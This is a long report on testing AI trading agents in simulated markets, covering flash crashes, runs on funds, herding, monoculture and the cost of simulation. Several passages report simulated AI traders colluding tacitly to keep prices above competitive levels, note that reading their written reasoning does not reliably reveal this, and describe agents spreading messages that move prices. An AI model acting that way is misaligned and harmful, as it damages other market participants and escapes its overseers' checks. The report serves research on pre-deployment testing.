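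Bookstaber and Paddrik started a sell-off by giving each impatient trader's order a 60 per cent chance of being a sale, up from 50 per cent, until these traders had together sold a set amount more than they had bought. At first the price impact grew in proportion to the amount sold. Past a certain point it grew faster and faster, and the impact in the worst runs was far larger than the average. Dealers holding too much inventory sometimes had to sell as well.

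The price impact depended mainly on the number of dealers when selling was light, and on the number of patient investors when it was heavy. Someone who tested the market only with small sales would therefore recommend more dealers, even though a serious sell-off calls for bringing in patient investors sooner. Bookstaber and Paddrik discuss remedies including circuit breakers, more funding for dealers and government purchases, but did not simulate any of them.

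### Trading speed and circuit breakers

In *The deeds of speed* (2018), Kårvik, Noss and colleagues simulated circuit breakers, rules that pause trading after a large price move. They fitted their model to the exchange rate between sterling and the dollar in the first week of October 2016. That week ended with a flash crash in which sterling fell by nearly 10 per cent in about 40 seconds and recovered most of the loss within ten minutes, according to Bank Underground's *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018).

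The model simulates a seven-and-a-half-hour trading day in one-second steps, with five traders. Each second, every trader has a certain probability of being able to act. A fundamental trader estimates what the currency is worth and buys more the further the price falls below that estimate. A momentum trader sells when the price has been falling, and a noise trader buys and sells at random. The other two are dealers, who place all the limit orders. After a large price move, they offer to trade smaller amounts in case the other side knows something they don't, and they lower their prices when they see heavy selling.

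When all five traders could act about equally often, prices stayed stable, even though the momentum trader and the dealers follow rules that can make a fall worse. Kårvik and colleagues then let the momentum trader and one of the dealers act much more often than the others. An initial fall could then lead the fast dealer to pull its orders while the momentum trader sold, and the price collapsed before the fundamental trader could buy. These flash crashes became more common as the gap in speed widened. Without that gap, a large initial price move was not enough to cause one.

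Kårvik and colleagues call this tentative evidence that the growth of high-frequency trading has led to flash crashes. The caution is justified because they fitted the model with all traders at the same speed, using target statistics from 3 October, four days before sterling crashed. The simulated crashes appeared only after they changed the speeds, so the model's fit to ordinary trading is weak evidence that the crashes are realistic.

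Circuit breakers made the simulated crashes rarer and smaller. During a pause, the slow fundamental trader can notice that the price is too low, and it places buy orders when trading resumes. This depends on such a trader being in the market. The model's fundamental trader never lowers its estimate of the asset's value in response to other traders' selling, and it has no limit on how much it can buy. If every participant took the falling price as bad news, a pause would bring in no buyers.

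These results suggest measuring how quickly each AI agent responds compared with the others, as well as how it responds. A population of equally fast agents might be stable in a test but unstable in a market where the likely buyers are people, or slower agents that need several minutes to decide.

### Comparing rules on the same simulated market

Braun-Munzinger and colleagues reused the same sets of random trades when they changed the dealer, the momentum funds or the investors, so any difference in the results came from the change and not from chance. A tester could do the same with AI agents by replacing the momentum funds with copies of a candidate agent, then running the same shocks with and without a limit on the copies' trading. How much a rule helps can depend on the size of the shock, as it did for slower redemptions and extra dealers, so a test of two position limits would need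 to cover severe shocks as well as ordinary trading.

A harder problem is that the traders in these models do not change their behaviour when the market's rules change. Those in Kårvik and colleagues' model cannot anticipate a circuit breaker and rush to sell before it halts trading, because their decision rules do not take one into account. An AI agent might do so. A tester with access to the agent can check by telling it about the circuit breaker in only some runs and comparing how much it sells as the price nears the level that would halt trading.

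## Putting AI systems into a simulated market

Every trader in the models described so far follows a rule that someone could work through by hand. A dealer in Bookstaber and Paddrik's market always cuts its buy orders by the same formula as it nears its holding limit. A language-model agent has no such written rule. It receives text and replies with text, and its reply to the same text can change from one run to the next. The modeller has to decide what the agent sees, what instructions it gets, and how its reply becomes a trade, but no longer has to invent the agent's behaviour. The agent might still behave differently with real money.

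### From market data to an order

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built an open-source simulated stock market and printed one agent's decision in full:

1. The program writes out the state of the market as text. The share last traded at $29. It pays an expected dividend of $1.40 a round, and cash earns 5 per cent. The agent has 10,000 shares and about $1 million.
2. The program sends this to the model with a standing instruction: "You are a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies." The agent's memory consists of recent prices and its own open orders, which the program includes in the text.
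3. The model replies in a fixed format, with fields for its valuation, price forecast, orders and reasons. Here it divides $1.40 by 0.05 to value the share at $28, and offers to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50.
4. The program checks that the reply fits the format and that the agent has the shares or cash it needs.
5. The market clears. Language models are too slow to trade in real time, so the program collects a round of orders, shuffles them and then matches buyers with sellers. The book already contains offers of 4,400 shares at $29 and 1,000 at $29.50, so the speculator's offer has to wait behind them.

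Programs differ in how they handle orders that an agent cannot fulfil. Lopez-Lira's program can reduce a purchase to what the agent can afford. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026), an invalid order could become a decision to hold. Suppose an agent with 10,000 shares tries to sell 12,000 in a falling market. One program would sell 10,000 and another would sell nothing, so this small choice could remove a crash from the results. A tester should at least count the rejected orders. Badly formatted replies are a smaller worry, since Li and Bandyopadhyay found none in 115,500 decisions by fairly small models.

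Trading in rounds also hides differences in speed. In Kårvik and colleagues' currency market, crashes appeared only when some traders could act much more often than others. A market where every agent acts once a round cannot produce that kind of crash, so the modeller would have to let fast agents act in more rounds than slow ones.

### Lopez-Lira's market

The basic version has eight agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and lasts 15 to 20 rounds. Each agent's instructions give it a strategy, such as value investing, following trends or acting as a dealer. Rule-based agents can trade in the same market for comparison.

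The agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money, and Lopez-Lira concludes that they do not pursue profit unless told to. A developer who tests a trading agent with sensible instructions may therefore learn little about how it will trade when a customer gives it reckless ones.

The agents were better at correcting low prices than high ones. The share's true value was $28. When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28, but when it started at $56, it stayed well above $28 for all 15 rounds. This may be due more to the mix of agents than to GPT-4o, because two of the eight had instructions to be optimistic and none had instructions to be pessimistic.

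The software can also test one agent alone. It keeps the true value fixed, sets the price at levels from 0.1 to 3.5 times that value, and collects repeated decisions at each price. A tester could vary the size of a recent price fall in the same way to measure s, the amount an agent sells after a 1 per cent fall, which is needed to calculate the fire-sale ratio Ns/D.

In November 2025 Lopez-Lira presented a version with borrowing, margin calls, forced sales and messages between agents. In one five-round run, two "influencer" agents posted that the share was cheap. Four "herd followers" repeated the message and bought, and the price rose from $28 to $30.80. The influencers then posted that the share was overvalued, and the price fell. Because the modeller had assigned these roles, the run shows that messages can move the simulated price, but not that agents would manipulate a market unprompted.

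### TwinMarket

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated Chinese stock investors on a larger scale in *TwinMarket*. Their main experiment ran 100 GPT-4o agents through five months of 2023, and another used 1,000. They gave the agents habits, such as selling winning investments too early, based on the records of 639 real users of an investment website.

Each simulated day, an agent reads news and forum posts, searches for more information, decides what to trade, and may post or repost on the forum. It also updates a written statement of its beliefs about the market. Agents that trade similarly are more likely to see each other's posts. All trades go through a single daily auction, and no price can move more than 10 per cent in a day. The limit follows Chinese market rules, but it also caps how fast a simulated market can crash.

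In one test, Yang and colleagues replaced ordinary news with alarming rumours and sent them to the best-connected agents. The ratio of selling to buying rose from 0.495 to 0.997, and prices fell. The researchers describe this as overreaction and herding. But the rumours included a shipping company's imminent bankruptcy and a collapse in demand for luxury goods, so an investor who believed them would have good reason to sell without copying anyone. A clearer test of herding would send the same rumours to agents who could not see each other's posts.

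### Choices that change the result

Researchers have varied several parts of these simulations:

- **Model and version:** *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) compared three model families and found that they differed in how aggressively they traded when the price seemed wrong. But replacing GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in TwinMarket hardly changed how closely the simulated index followed the real one.
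- **Instructions:** StockAgent, a system that *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) uses as a baseline, tells value investors to trade no more than 60 per cent of their wealth at a time. Such a cap limits how quickly they can sell.
- **Memory:** TwinMarket's error roughly doubled when agents could not update their beliefs. Other designs store more. A survey by Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, describes an agent called FinMem that keeps daily news and quarterly reports in separate layers of memory.
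- **Tools:** When TwinMarket agents could not search for information, the error more than tripled.
- **Randomness:** A setting called temperature controls how much a model's replies vary. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.3 barely changed the number of trades in TwinMarket, but made the average trade 26 per cent larger.
- **Communication:** With the forum switched off, the correlation between TwinMarket's index and the real one fell from 0.77 to −0.50.

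Most of the TwinMarket figures measure how well the simulation matched one period of market history. They show that a choice affects this match, but not whether it makes a crash more likely. Across three repeated runs with GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the error was 31 per cent of its average, so small differences between single runs could easily be due to chance.

The market's rules also affect the results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that language models priced an asset close to its true value. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) found that markets of language models approached the efficient price slowly or not at all. The experiments were different, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) kept the agents and their payoffs the same and changed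 only the rules of exchange, which altered the results about as much as large differences between model families did.

### The mix of agents

The hardest choice to settle before deployment is which agents to include in the simulated market, because a developer can copy its own agent exactly but has to guess which others it will meet. Rivals have no reason to publish their models or instructions, and many of the agents do not exist yet. In November 2026 traders still thought AI agents that trade on their own were far off, as St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*.

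Who owns the agents matters as well as which model they use. If one firm runs 50 agents on the same pool of borrowed money, one agent's loss can force all of them to sell. Fifty owners with separate accounts would not have that problem, even if they all used the same model.

Knowing every agent in a market is not enough to predict who will trade on a given day. Li and Bandyopadhyay ran markets with five agents from each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They announced layoffs at a company with either the bare facts or added explanation. With the explanation, Mistral agents chose to trade in 74.7 per cent of their decisions, up from 14 per cent. Their share of all orders rose from 17.5 to 57.4 per cent, although they were still a third of the population. Across 30 pairs of runs, the agents together went from placing 54 more sell orders than buy orders to placing 55 more buy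 orders than sell orders.

In a second case, about a company raising money, different wording also changed which models traded, but net selling barely changed because the models' responses cancelled out. A later experiment with six new events added one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts. Averaged over the events, agents from every family traded less, but some families cut back more than others, so their shares of the trading changed. In three of the six events, which families gained share depended on the exact wording. In the first two cases, the background orders were too large for the agents to move the price much, so these results are about the agents' orders rather than crashes.

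A tester therefore needs to try many populations and many ways of presenting the same news. Dividing a population among five models in steps of 10 per cent gives 1,001 possible mixes, and varying the models' instructions adds more combinations to test.

### Project Logos

The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building their own simulated market. The BIS launched *Project Logos* on 4 June 2026 to study language-model agents working as portfolio managers, who decide how to divide money among investments. The BIS lists five aims:

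1. Observe how language-model agents behave in conditions like those of a market.
2. Compare them with rule-based agents.
3. Find out what makes their decisions correlated.
4. Examine amplification effects under stress and uncertainty.
5. Explore ways to change their behaviour.

Comparing AI agents with rule-based agents is especially useful for explaining a simulation's outcome. If both kinds of agent face the same market and the same shock, any difference in the outcome comes from how they make decisions. If a similar crash happens with both, the cause may be something they share, such as limited market depth or a borrowing limit, in which case a different AI model would not prevent it.

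Because the project focuses on portfolio managers, it is more relevant to slow shifts of money between investments than to orders that last only seconds. Its planned outputs are a working prototype and a report. The BIS lists the project as ongoing on a page last updated on 4 June, and no results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

### What a run costs

The number of model calls in a run is the number of agents times the number of steps times the calls per decision. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) estimates the cost of simulating 10,000 agents that each make one decision in each of 50 periods, which takes 500,000 calls. At the prices and speeds from the paper's experiments, the simulation would cost about $25 with Luna, a cheap model, and $585 with Gemini Argon. With ten calls running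 at once, it would take 29 hours with Luna and 85 with Argon.

Finding a rare crash takes many runs. Simulating 200 agents for 100 steps, with one call per decision, takes 20,000 calls. Braun-Munzinger and colleagues used 250 runs to find their extreme outcomes. If a tester simulated a mild and a severe shock, each with and without a position limit, 250 runs for each combination would take 20 million calls and cost about $1,000 with Luna or $23,000 with Argon. Argon would need 141 days with ten calls at once, or about 34 hours with 1,000 at once.

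More elaborate agents cost more. A TwinMarket agent answers about eight prompts a day, plus one for each forum post it reads. With four posts, each day's decision takes about 12 calls, and the same experiment costs between $12,000 and $280,000. Saxena and colleagues used short prompts, so an agent that reads long reports would cost even more. Even with one call per decision, repeating the experiment for all 1,001 mixes would cost between $1 million and $23 million.

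A large AI developer could afford some of this, but many academic groups could not. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that high costs can rule out the repeated runs and changes in settings that are routine with rule-based agents.

### Cheaper imitations

Letting several agents share a model call saves money. *PhysicsAgentABM* (2026) does most of its reasoning once for each group of similar agents, which cut the calls per step from 8,250 to 1,233. Sharing calls is risky in a test for herding, because agents may act alike only because they share a judgement.

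Another way is to train a small program to copy the large model's decisions. *APS* (2026) describes such a copy, trained on 8 million decisions from a simulation of a million agents and then used to simulate 10 million agents. The copy always outputs the most likely next state for each agent, so it leaves out the unusual responses that might start a crash. It also generally needs retraining when the original model, the prompt or the population changes.

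Saxena and colleagues tested decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. The cheapest of the leading models could make the same 500,000 decisions for about $3. Decision models matched the spread of human choices better than large language models did, so they may be good for simulating the people in a market.

But they could be misleading substitutes for AI agents. In an experiment on choosing between two jobs, people and the best decision models changed their choices gradually as the difference in pay grew, while large language models switched abruptly. If trading agents also switch abruptly, a smoother imitation would sell a little after every price fall and fail to reproduce the point at which the real agents all sell together.

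Imitations can still work well for some overall outcomes. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduced eight published simulations with a few dollars of model calls. Two of its advance predictions about when the method would work failed, and it traced both failures to curvature in the agents' responses, meaning that behaviour did not change in proportion to conditions. Selling thresholds are an extreme case of such curvature.

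A tester could use imitations to search many mixes of agents for signs of trouble, then rerun the worst ones with the real agents. Rerunning a random sample of the mixes that looked safe would also make sense, because an imitation that smooths out a threshold would make an unsafe mix look safe.

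## Runs, herding and collusion among simulated AI traders

In Braun-Munzinger and colleagues' model of bond funds, investors could not withdraw money just because they expected others to. In *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025), AI investors have to decide whether to withdraw for that reason. Like most experiments on groups of AI traders, the paper reduces the market to a small game in which economists can work out what a sensible investor would do.

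### A run on a simulated fund

Fifty investors each own one share of a fund. Twenty of them never sell. The other 30 each decide, without seeing the others' choices, whether to redeem now or stay until the fund's investments pay out. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that 1 quickly the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If W investors redeem, each one who stays gets

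2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing.

Suppose θ is 0.6. An investor who stays gets 1.2 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others redeem, and only 0.79 if all 29 of the others do. The right choice therefore depends on what the others will do. This is not so at the extremes:

- When θ is below 0.5, staying pays less than 1 even if nobody else redeems, so everyone should redeem.
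- When θ is above about 0.76, staying pays more than 1 even if all the others redeem, so everyone should stay.
- Between those values there are two equilibria, outcomes in which no investor could do better by changing only its own choice. Either everyone stays or everyone redeems. All of them would be better off staying, but theory does not settle which will happen.

Anand and colleagues first tested each type of AI investor as the only one able to redeem. Both types switched from redeeming to staying at a θ of around 0.5, the correct threshold, so a tester who examined them one at a time would have passed both. With 30 active investors, the two types behaved very differently.

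### Why the Q-learning investors all redeemed

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff in each situation. Each investor has one estimate for redeeming and one for staying at each level of θ. The investor usually picks the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks at random, and the random picks become rarer over 500,000 rounds. After each round, the investor replaces its estimate for the action it took with 0.9 times the old estimate plus 0.1 times the payoff.

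When the payoff from staying depended only on θ and the number of redemptions, the Q-learning investors coordinated well. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. An investor who assumed that each of the others was tossing a coin would switch at the same θ.

Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default. The fund's investments doubled in value with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing. The average payoff was the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should not change its decision. But the Q-learning investors now all redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.85, including some at which staying pays more on average whatever the others do.

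Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying pays 2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.6. If an investor's estimate starts at 1.6 and each default cuts it by a tenth, five defaults in a row bring it down to 0.94. Redeeming pays a certain 1, so the investor redeems. From then on, it learns about staying only through its increasingly rare experiments. If the others have redeemed too, a successful experiment pays only 1.31, which raises the estimate to 0.98, still below 1. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

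The run can take a long time to appear. At a θ of 0.8, the investors at first learned to stay and only later drifted towards redeeming, so a tester who stopped early would have recorded a stable fund. The investors drifted sooner when each new payoff had more weight in the estimate, and the slowest learners had not started to run by the end of the simulation.

The result also depends on how bad a default is. When investors who stayed received 0.75 even after a default, with a smaller payoff after success to keep the average the same, the switching point fell by about 0.2. The investors then no longer redeemed in the range where staying was always better.

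With default risk, a θ of 0.8 means a one-in-five chance of losing everything, so a cautious human might also redeem. It is also unclear how much of the bias comes from the group. Anand and colleagues tested a single investor without default risk, and a lone Q-learner facing that risk might learn the same bias. Other investors make the bias harder to unlearn because their redemptions reduce the payoff from staying invested.

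### Why identical language models split

The language-model investors were separate copies of DeepSeek's R1. Each copy received the same written description of the game and made one decision, with no earlier rounds to learn from. Adding default risk hardly changed their choices, because they worked out the average payoff. All of them redeemed when θ was low and stayed when it was high, but in the middle range they split.

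The copies interpreted the game correctly. When θ is 0.55, staying stops being worthwhile once about 13.3 others redeem, and the copies' calculations averaged 13.6. They differed in what they assumed about the other investors. Anand and colleagues used another language model to sort the copies' written reasoning. Copies stayed if they assumed everyone would recognise that staying was best for the group. They redeemed if they assumed the others would play safe, treated either choice as equally likely, or prepared for the worst case. The temperature was zero, which should make replies nearly identical, but tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to lead to different lines of reasoning.

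Fewer copies redeemed when the prompt described "Action A" and "Action B" without mentioning a fund. Anand and colleagues suspect that mentioning money makes the model more cautious, but they did not test this.

In these runs, every investor knew the exact value of θ. The researchers then gave each investor only a private signal, equal to θ plus a random error. Theory now predicts a single outcome, in which investors redeem if their signal is below about 0.57 and stay if it is above. The language models followed this prediction closely. With θ at 0.55 and errors of up to 0.05, all 30 copies reasoned that everyone would use a cutoff. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed, this time because their signals differed.

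The Q-learning investors also behaved much as the theory predicts when the errors were no larger than 0.01. With errors of up to 0.05, they redeemed too often, though some always stayed and the mix of redeeming and staying was stable. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the European Central Bank, describes Q-learners as unresponsive to private signals. That is too strong, since the size of the errors clearly affected them.

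The experiment simulated only the decision to redeem, so it is an inference that the type of AI will affect the stability of real funds. The experiment also did not mix the two types of investor or link several funds together. Kazinnik named both as possible next steps in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025).

### Copying other traders

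Herding can mean that many traders buy or sell at once. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) define it more narrowly, as a trader ignoring its own information and copying the others. They repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, using language models in place of the people.

Hansen and Lee ran a trading game with copies of one model at a time, using Meta's Llama 3, Amazon's Nova Pro and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds, and each trader gets a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. Eight traders act one after another, and each can buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing. Everyone sees the trades, and a formula adjusts the price after each one.

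In one version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders should always follow their own signals. The models did so in 61 per cent of decisions and the professionals in 46 per cent. The models traded the same way regardless of their signal in 9 per cent of decisions, always against the crowd, while the professionals did so in 19 per cent.

Some of this independence was a mistake. In one session, the price had fallen to 15.52 after four sales in a row. An agent with an unfavourable signal valued the asset at 30, based only on the signal's 70 per cent accuracy, so it bought. If it had also considered the earlier trades, it would have valued the asset at about 7 and sold. The models ignored the trading history in nearly two-thirds of their decisions.

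In another version, copying can be the right choice. The formula assumes there is probably no news about the asset, so it changes the price only slightly after each trade, but the traders know there is news. After two purchases the price is about 58, but a trader who knows that both buyers probably had good signals should value the asset at about 69 even if its own signal is bad, so it should buy. Copying was the best choice in 37 per cent of the models' decisions, but they never did it. They followed their own signals 97 per cent of the time.

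When Hansen and Lee changed the instructions to tell the models when copying would be profitable, the models copied in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore end up with agents that herd even though the original model does not.

When the signals were labeled red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 made the wrong trade every time, while the newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected. All four models are now old, so current ones may not share this weakness or the reluctance to copy.

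Hansen and Lee infer that markets with more AI advice might have fewer bubbles. Their experiment does not simulate a bubble, and it gives each agent its own signal. Agents that always follow their own information would still sell together if they had the same information, or if they shared a model and interpreted the news the same way.

### Higher profits from trading less

Traders with private information face a conflict between what is best for each of them and what is best for them as a group. In an invented example, two traders know that an asset is worth 10 more than its current price, and each unit either of them buys raises the price by 1. If each buys 2.5 units, the price rises by 5 and each trader makes 12.5. If one buys 3.75 units instead, it makes 14.1 and the other makes 9.4. If both compete fully, each buys 3.3 units and makes 11.1. The traders make more money when both hold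 back, but the price then stops 5 short of the asset's true value instead of 3.3 short.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that AI traders can learn to restrain their trading without agreement, communication or intent. According to slides by Hao Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, several Q-learning traders in the simulation play a standard trading game repeatedly. After enough rounds, their profits settle above the competitive level.

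Fair Observer describes two ways this happens. In the first, the programs learn a price trigger. They trade modestly as long as the price suggests that the others are doing the same, and they punish any deviation. A trader that buys too much gains once and then loses during the punishment. In the second, the programs share a learning bias, and no punishment is needed. For example, if a large order happens to lose money, a program may lower its estimate of what large orders earn and stop trying them. When every program does this, they all trade too little and their profits rise. This resembles the hot stove effect in the redemption game, except that there the shared bias cost the investors money.

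The simulations show that simple learning programs can reach such an outcome in a market with fixed rules. They do not show that it happens in real markets, where other traders can enter and compete away the profits. In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) also objects to the word "collusion", pointing out that it means a secret agreement and that the Wharton paper says there is none. Without an agreement, the law may have no one to punish. This matters less for testing agents before deployment, because prices end up further from true value either way.

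Language models can behave similarly. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 pricing agents quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, and small changes in wording raised or lowered those prices. In a simulated auction market, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Reading the agents' reasoning does not reliably catch this behavior. In one comparison, the model whose written reasoning best matched its actions still kept prices above the competitive level. Most of this evidence comes from simulated markets, and few studies have observed AI agents trading together in a live one.

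### Learning traders that never met

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of trader, each with a different reward, on about two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. The "rational" trader was rewarded for returns and penalized for risk and frequent trading. The "manipulator" got a bonus for trading a lot, and the "herd-follower" got one for holding a coin whose price had been rising. The herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while the manipulators had the fewest but longest.

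These findings describe how each trader behaved on its own and do not show effects on a market. Each trader learned separately from past prices that its orders could not change, so the manipulator could not manipulate the market. "Stress" means an hour in which the trader's own portfolio lost more than 2 per cent. The results also come from one training run per set-up, and in two of those runs the rational trader learned to hold nothing. Aldridge and colleagues present the effects on markets as hypotheses and say the natural next step is a simulator in which all three types trade together.

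*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) has since added the missing interaction. In its model, herd-followers buy after every rise and sell after every fall, while rational traders can bet with the last price move, bet against it or stay out. The rational traders can profit only by trading ahead of the herd, so they join it. When many of them do, stress lasts longer than with the herd alone. This is a mathematical result about idealised traders, and nobody has yet tested it on the three traders that Aldridge and colleagues trained.

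### The Bank of England's concerns

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, and that flaws in widely used models could cause many lenders to misjudge the same risks. At the time, autonomous AI trading did not appear to be widespread.

A year earlier, Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, had gone into more detail in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), describing what he called an extended thought experiment about trading programs built on neural networks. He worried that a tiny change in prices might flip such a program from buying to heavy selling, much as an invisible change to a photograph can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. He also worried that programs that profit from predicting other people's trades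 might learn to make a shock worse. He recommended extensive training, including in test environments cut off from the market, along with limits on losses, human oversight and a kill switch.

In October 2025 Hall told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, as Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, reported. His warning about collusion, volatility and liquidity, which Jakubowski reported, came in November 2026. The experiments support some of these concerns much better than others:

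| Concern | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|
| Agents sell or withdraw together under stress | Mixed. Q-learning investors ran on a fund when staying would have paid more. Language models split, and rarely copied each other unless told when it would pay. |
| Agents collude | The best supported, with both Q-learning traders and language models, though only in simulated markets. |
| A trivial change in the input reverses a decision | Some. Swapping the colours of two signals made one older model get every trade wrong, but nobody tested whether this could cause a crash. |
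| Agents learn to profit by making a shock worse | None, although theory suggests that rational traders would join a herd. |
| AI dealers stop offering to trade | None. The AI agents in the redemption, herding and three-trader studies were all investors or traders, not dealers. |
| Lenders share the same flawed model | None. These experiments contain no lending. |

The most serious gap is the lack of evidence on AI dealers. In the rule-based models of bond and currency markets, prices fell furthest when dealers had no capacity left to trade or cancelled their orders. An experiment with AI dealers would have to let them choose how much to offer and when to withdraw, which a game with a fixed pricing formula does not allow.

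### Small games and real markets

All these experiments are much simpler than a market. The language models in the redemption game got the exact payoff formula in their instructions, and the Q-learners practised one decision half a million times under rules that never changed. In the Federal Reserve experiment, eight agents traded one unit each. Agents in real markets would deal with many assets, changing conditions and human traders, and the effects found in the games might disappear or reverse.

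Hansen and Lee reply that they used a controlled game rather than a realistic market so that they could observe every decision and the model's explanation for it. In data from a real market, it is hard to separate the influence of AI from that of people, or deliberate copying from similar trades based on the same information. They call their conclusions about financial stability speculative.

Anand and colleagues make a stronger case for their game. They chose a standard model of investor withdrawals because bank runs and attacks on currencies have the same basic structure. They also checked whether the language models were just recognising a textbook problem. A version that described the scenario in plain language, with dollar amounts and no payoff formula, produced about the same redemptions.

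This is a good defence of the mechanism but not of the numbers. Any program that stops trying an action after bad luck could suffer from the hot stove effect. But the point at which the Q-learning investors stopped running rose from 0.85 to 0.95 when everyone could redeem and the fund could run out of money, and smaller losses lowered it, so no one could use it to predict when a real fund would face a run.

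Small games also have a known right answer, which realistic simulations lack. In the redemption game a tester can tell panic from prudence, and in the trading game they can compare the agents' profits with the competitive level. A tester could use a small game to look for bad behavior, then put the same agents into a larger model to see whether it matters there. In Braun-Munzinger and colleagues' bond market model, for example, AI investors could replace the rule based on past returns, and the tester could see whether a run on one fund spread to the others.

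## Shared models and correlated selling

Agents that rarely copy each other, like those in Hansen and Lee's trading game, may still sell at the same time if they run on the same model, because they share its errors and habits. This dependence of many agents on one model is called monoculture.

Adding agents averages out independent errors, but not an error they share. Suppose each of N agents decides how many shares to buy. The error in each decision has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the total contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average action:

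σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

Only the term containing N shrinks as the population grows. With 100 agents and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.307σ², so the standard deviation is about 0.55σ. If the agents were independent, it would be 0.1σ. A million agents with the same correlation would still have a standard deviation of about 0.55σ.

The correlation also gives an effective number of independent agents, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). For these 100 agents, with ρ = 0.3, it is 3.26. Adding more agents at the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

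### How alike the models are

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* applies this formula to AI agents. The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value. The rest was correlated enough that averaging even a large number of such models would leave about half the variance of a single one. More capable models behaved more alike, but having the same provider did not predict a higher correlation. The evidence is thin, because seven models give only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. The researchers also averaged five replies per scenario, which removes some randomness and probably makes the models look more alike than they would in single decisions.

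Other measurements vary widely. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested small open models on questions with two possible answers. Copies of one model had an error correlation of 0.70, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 were equivalent to hardly any more. Across different model families the correlation was 0.40. Training models to give answers people prefer raised the correlation considerably. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies.

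A tester can't take ρ directly from one of these studies, two of which measured answers rather than trades. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the result also depends on which models and questions the researchers include and on what they count as independent behaviour. Two agents that sell after a company's profits collapse, for example, may both be right. A tester can't rely on the number of companies involved either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that company and architecture labels are weak guides to whether models fail independently, so an audit has to measure the models' behaviour.

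Correlated behaviour can also be useful. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes a simulated market in which adding language-model traders brought the price closer to the true value when their information was sound. The effect reversed when every agent read commentary falsely claiming that the fair-value estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In a market with only these misinformed agents, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders.

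### A model of automated wealth management

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI agents that manage clients' savings. They hold 5 per cent of the stock market in the main version and follow fixed rules instead of calling a language model. This makes the simulation cheap: five years with 3,000 agents took about eight seconds on one processor core. Each simulated day has four parts:

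1. Each agent forms a view of 20 large US shares. The view combines a consensus common to all AI models, the opinion of the agent's own model, and the client's circumstances. The agent also expects recent price trends to continue.
2. If the client talks to the agent that day, the agent moves money towards the shares it prefers. Clients talk to their agents more often after large market moves.
3. Automatic risk rules run for every agent that has them. Half the agents have a volatility target, which cuts their shareholdings when prices become more turbulent. Thirty per cent have a drawdown rule, which halves their holdings once the client's portfolio has fallen more than 15 per cent from its peak.
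4. The agents' net orders move prices. The impact grows with the square root of the orders that the market has not yet absorbed, and it is larger when volatility is high.

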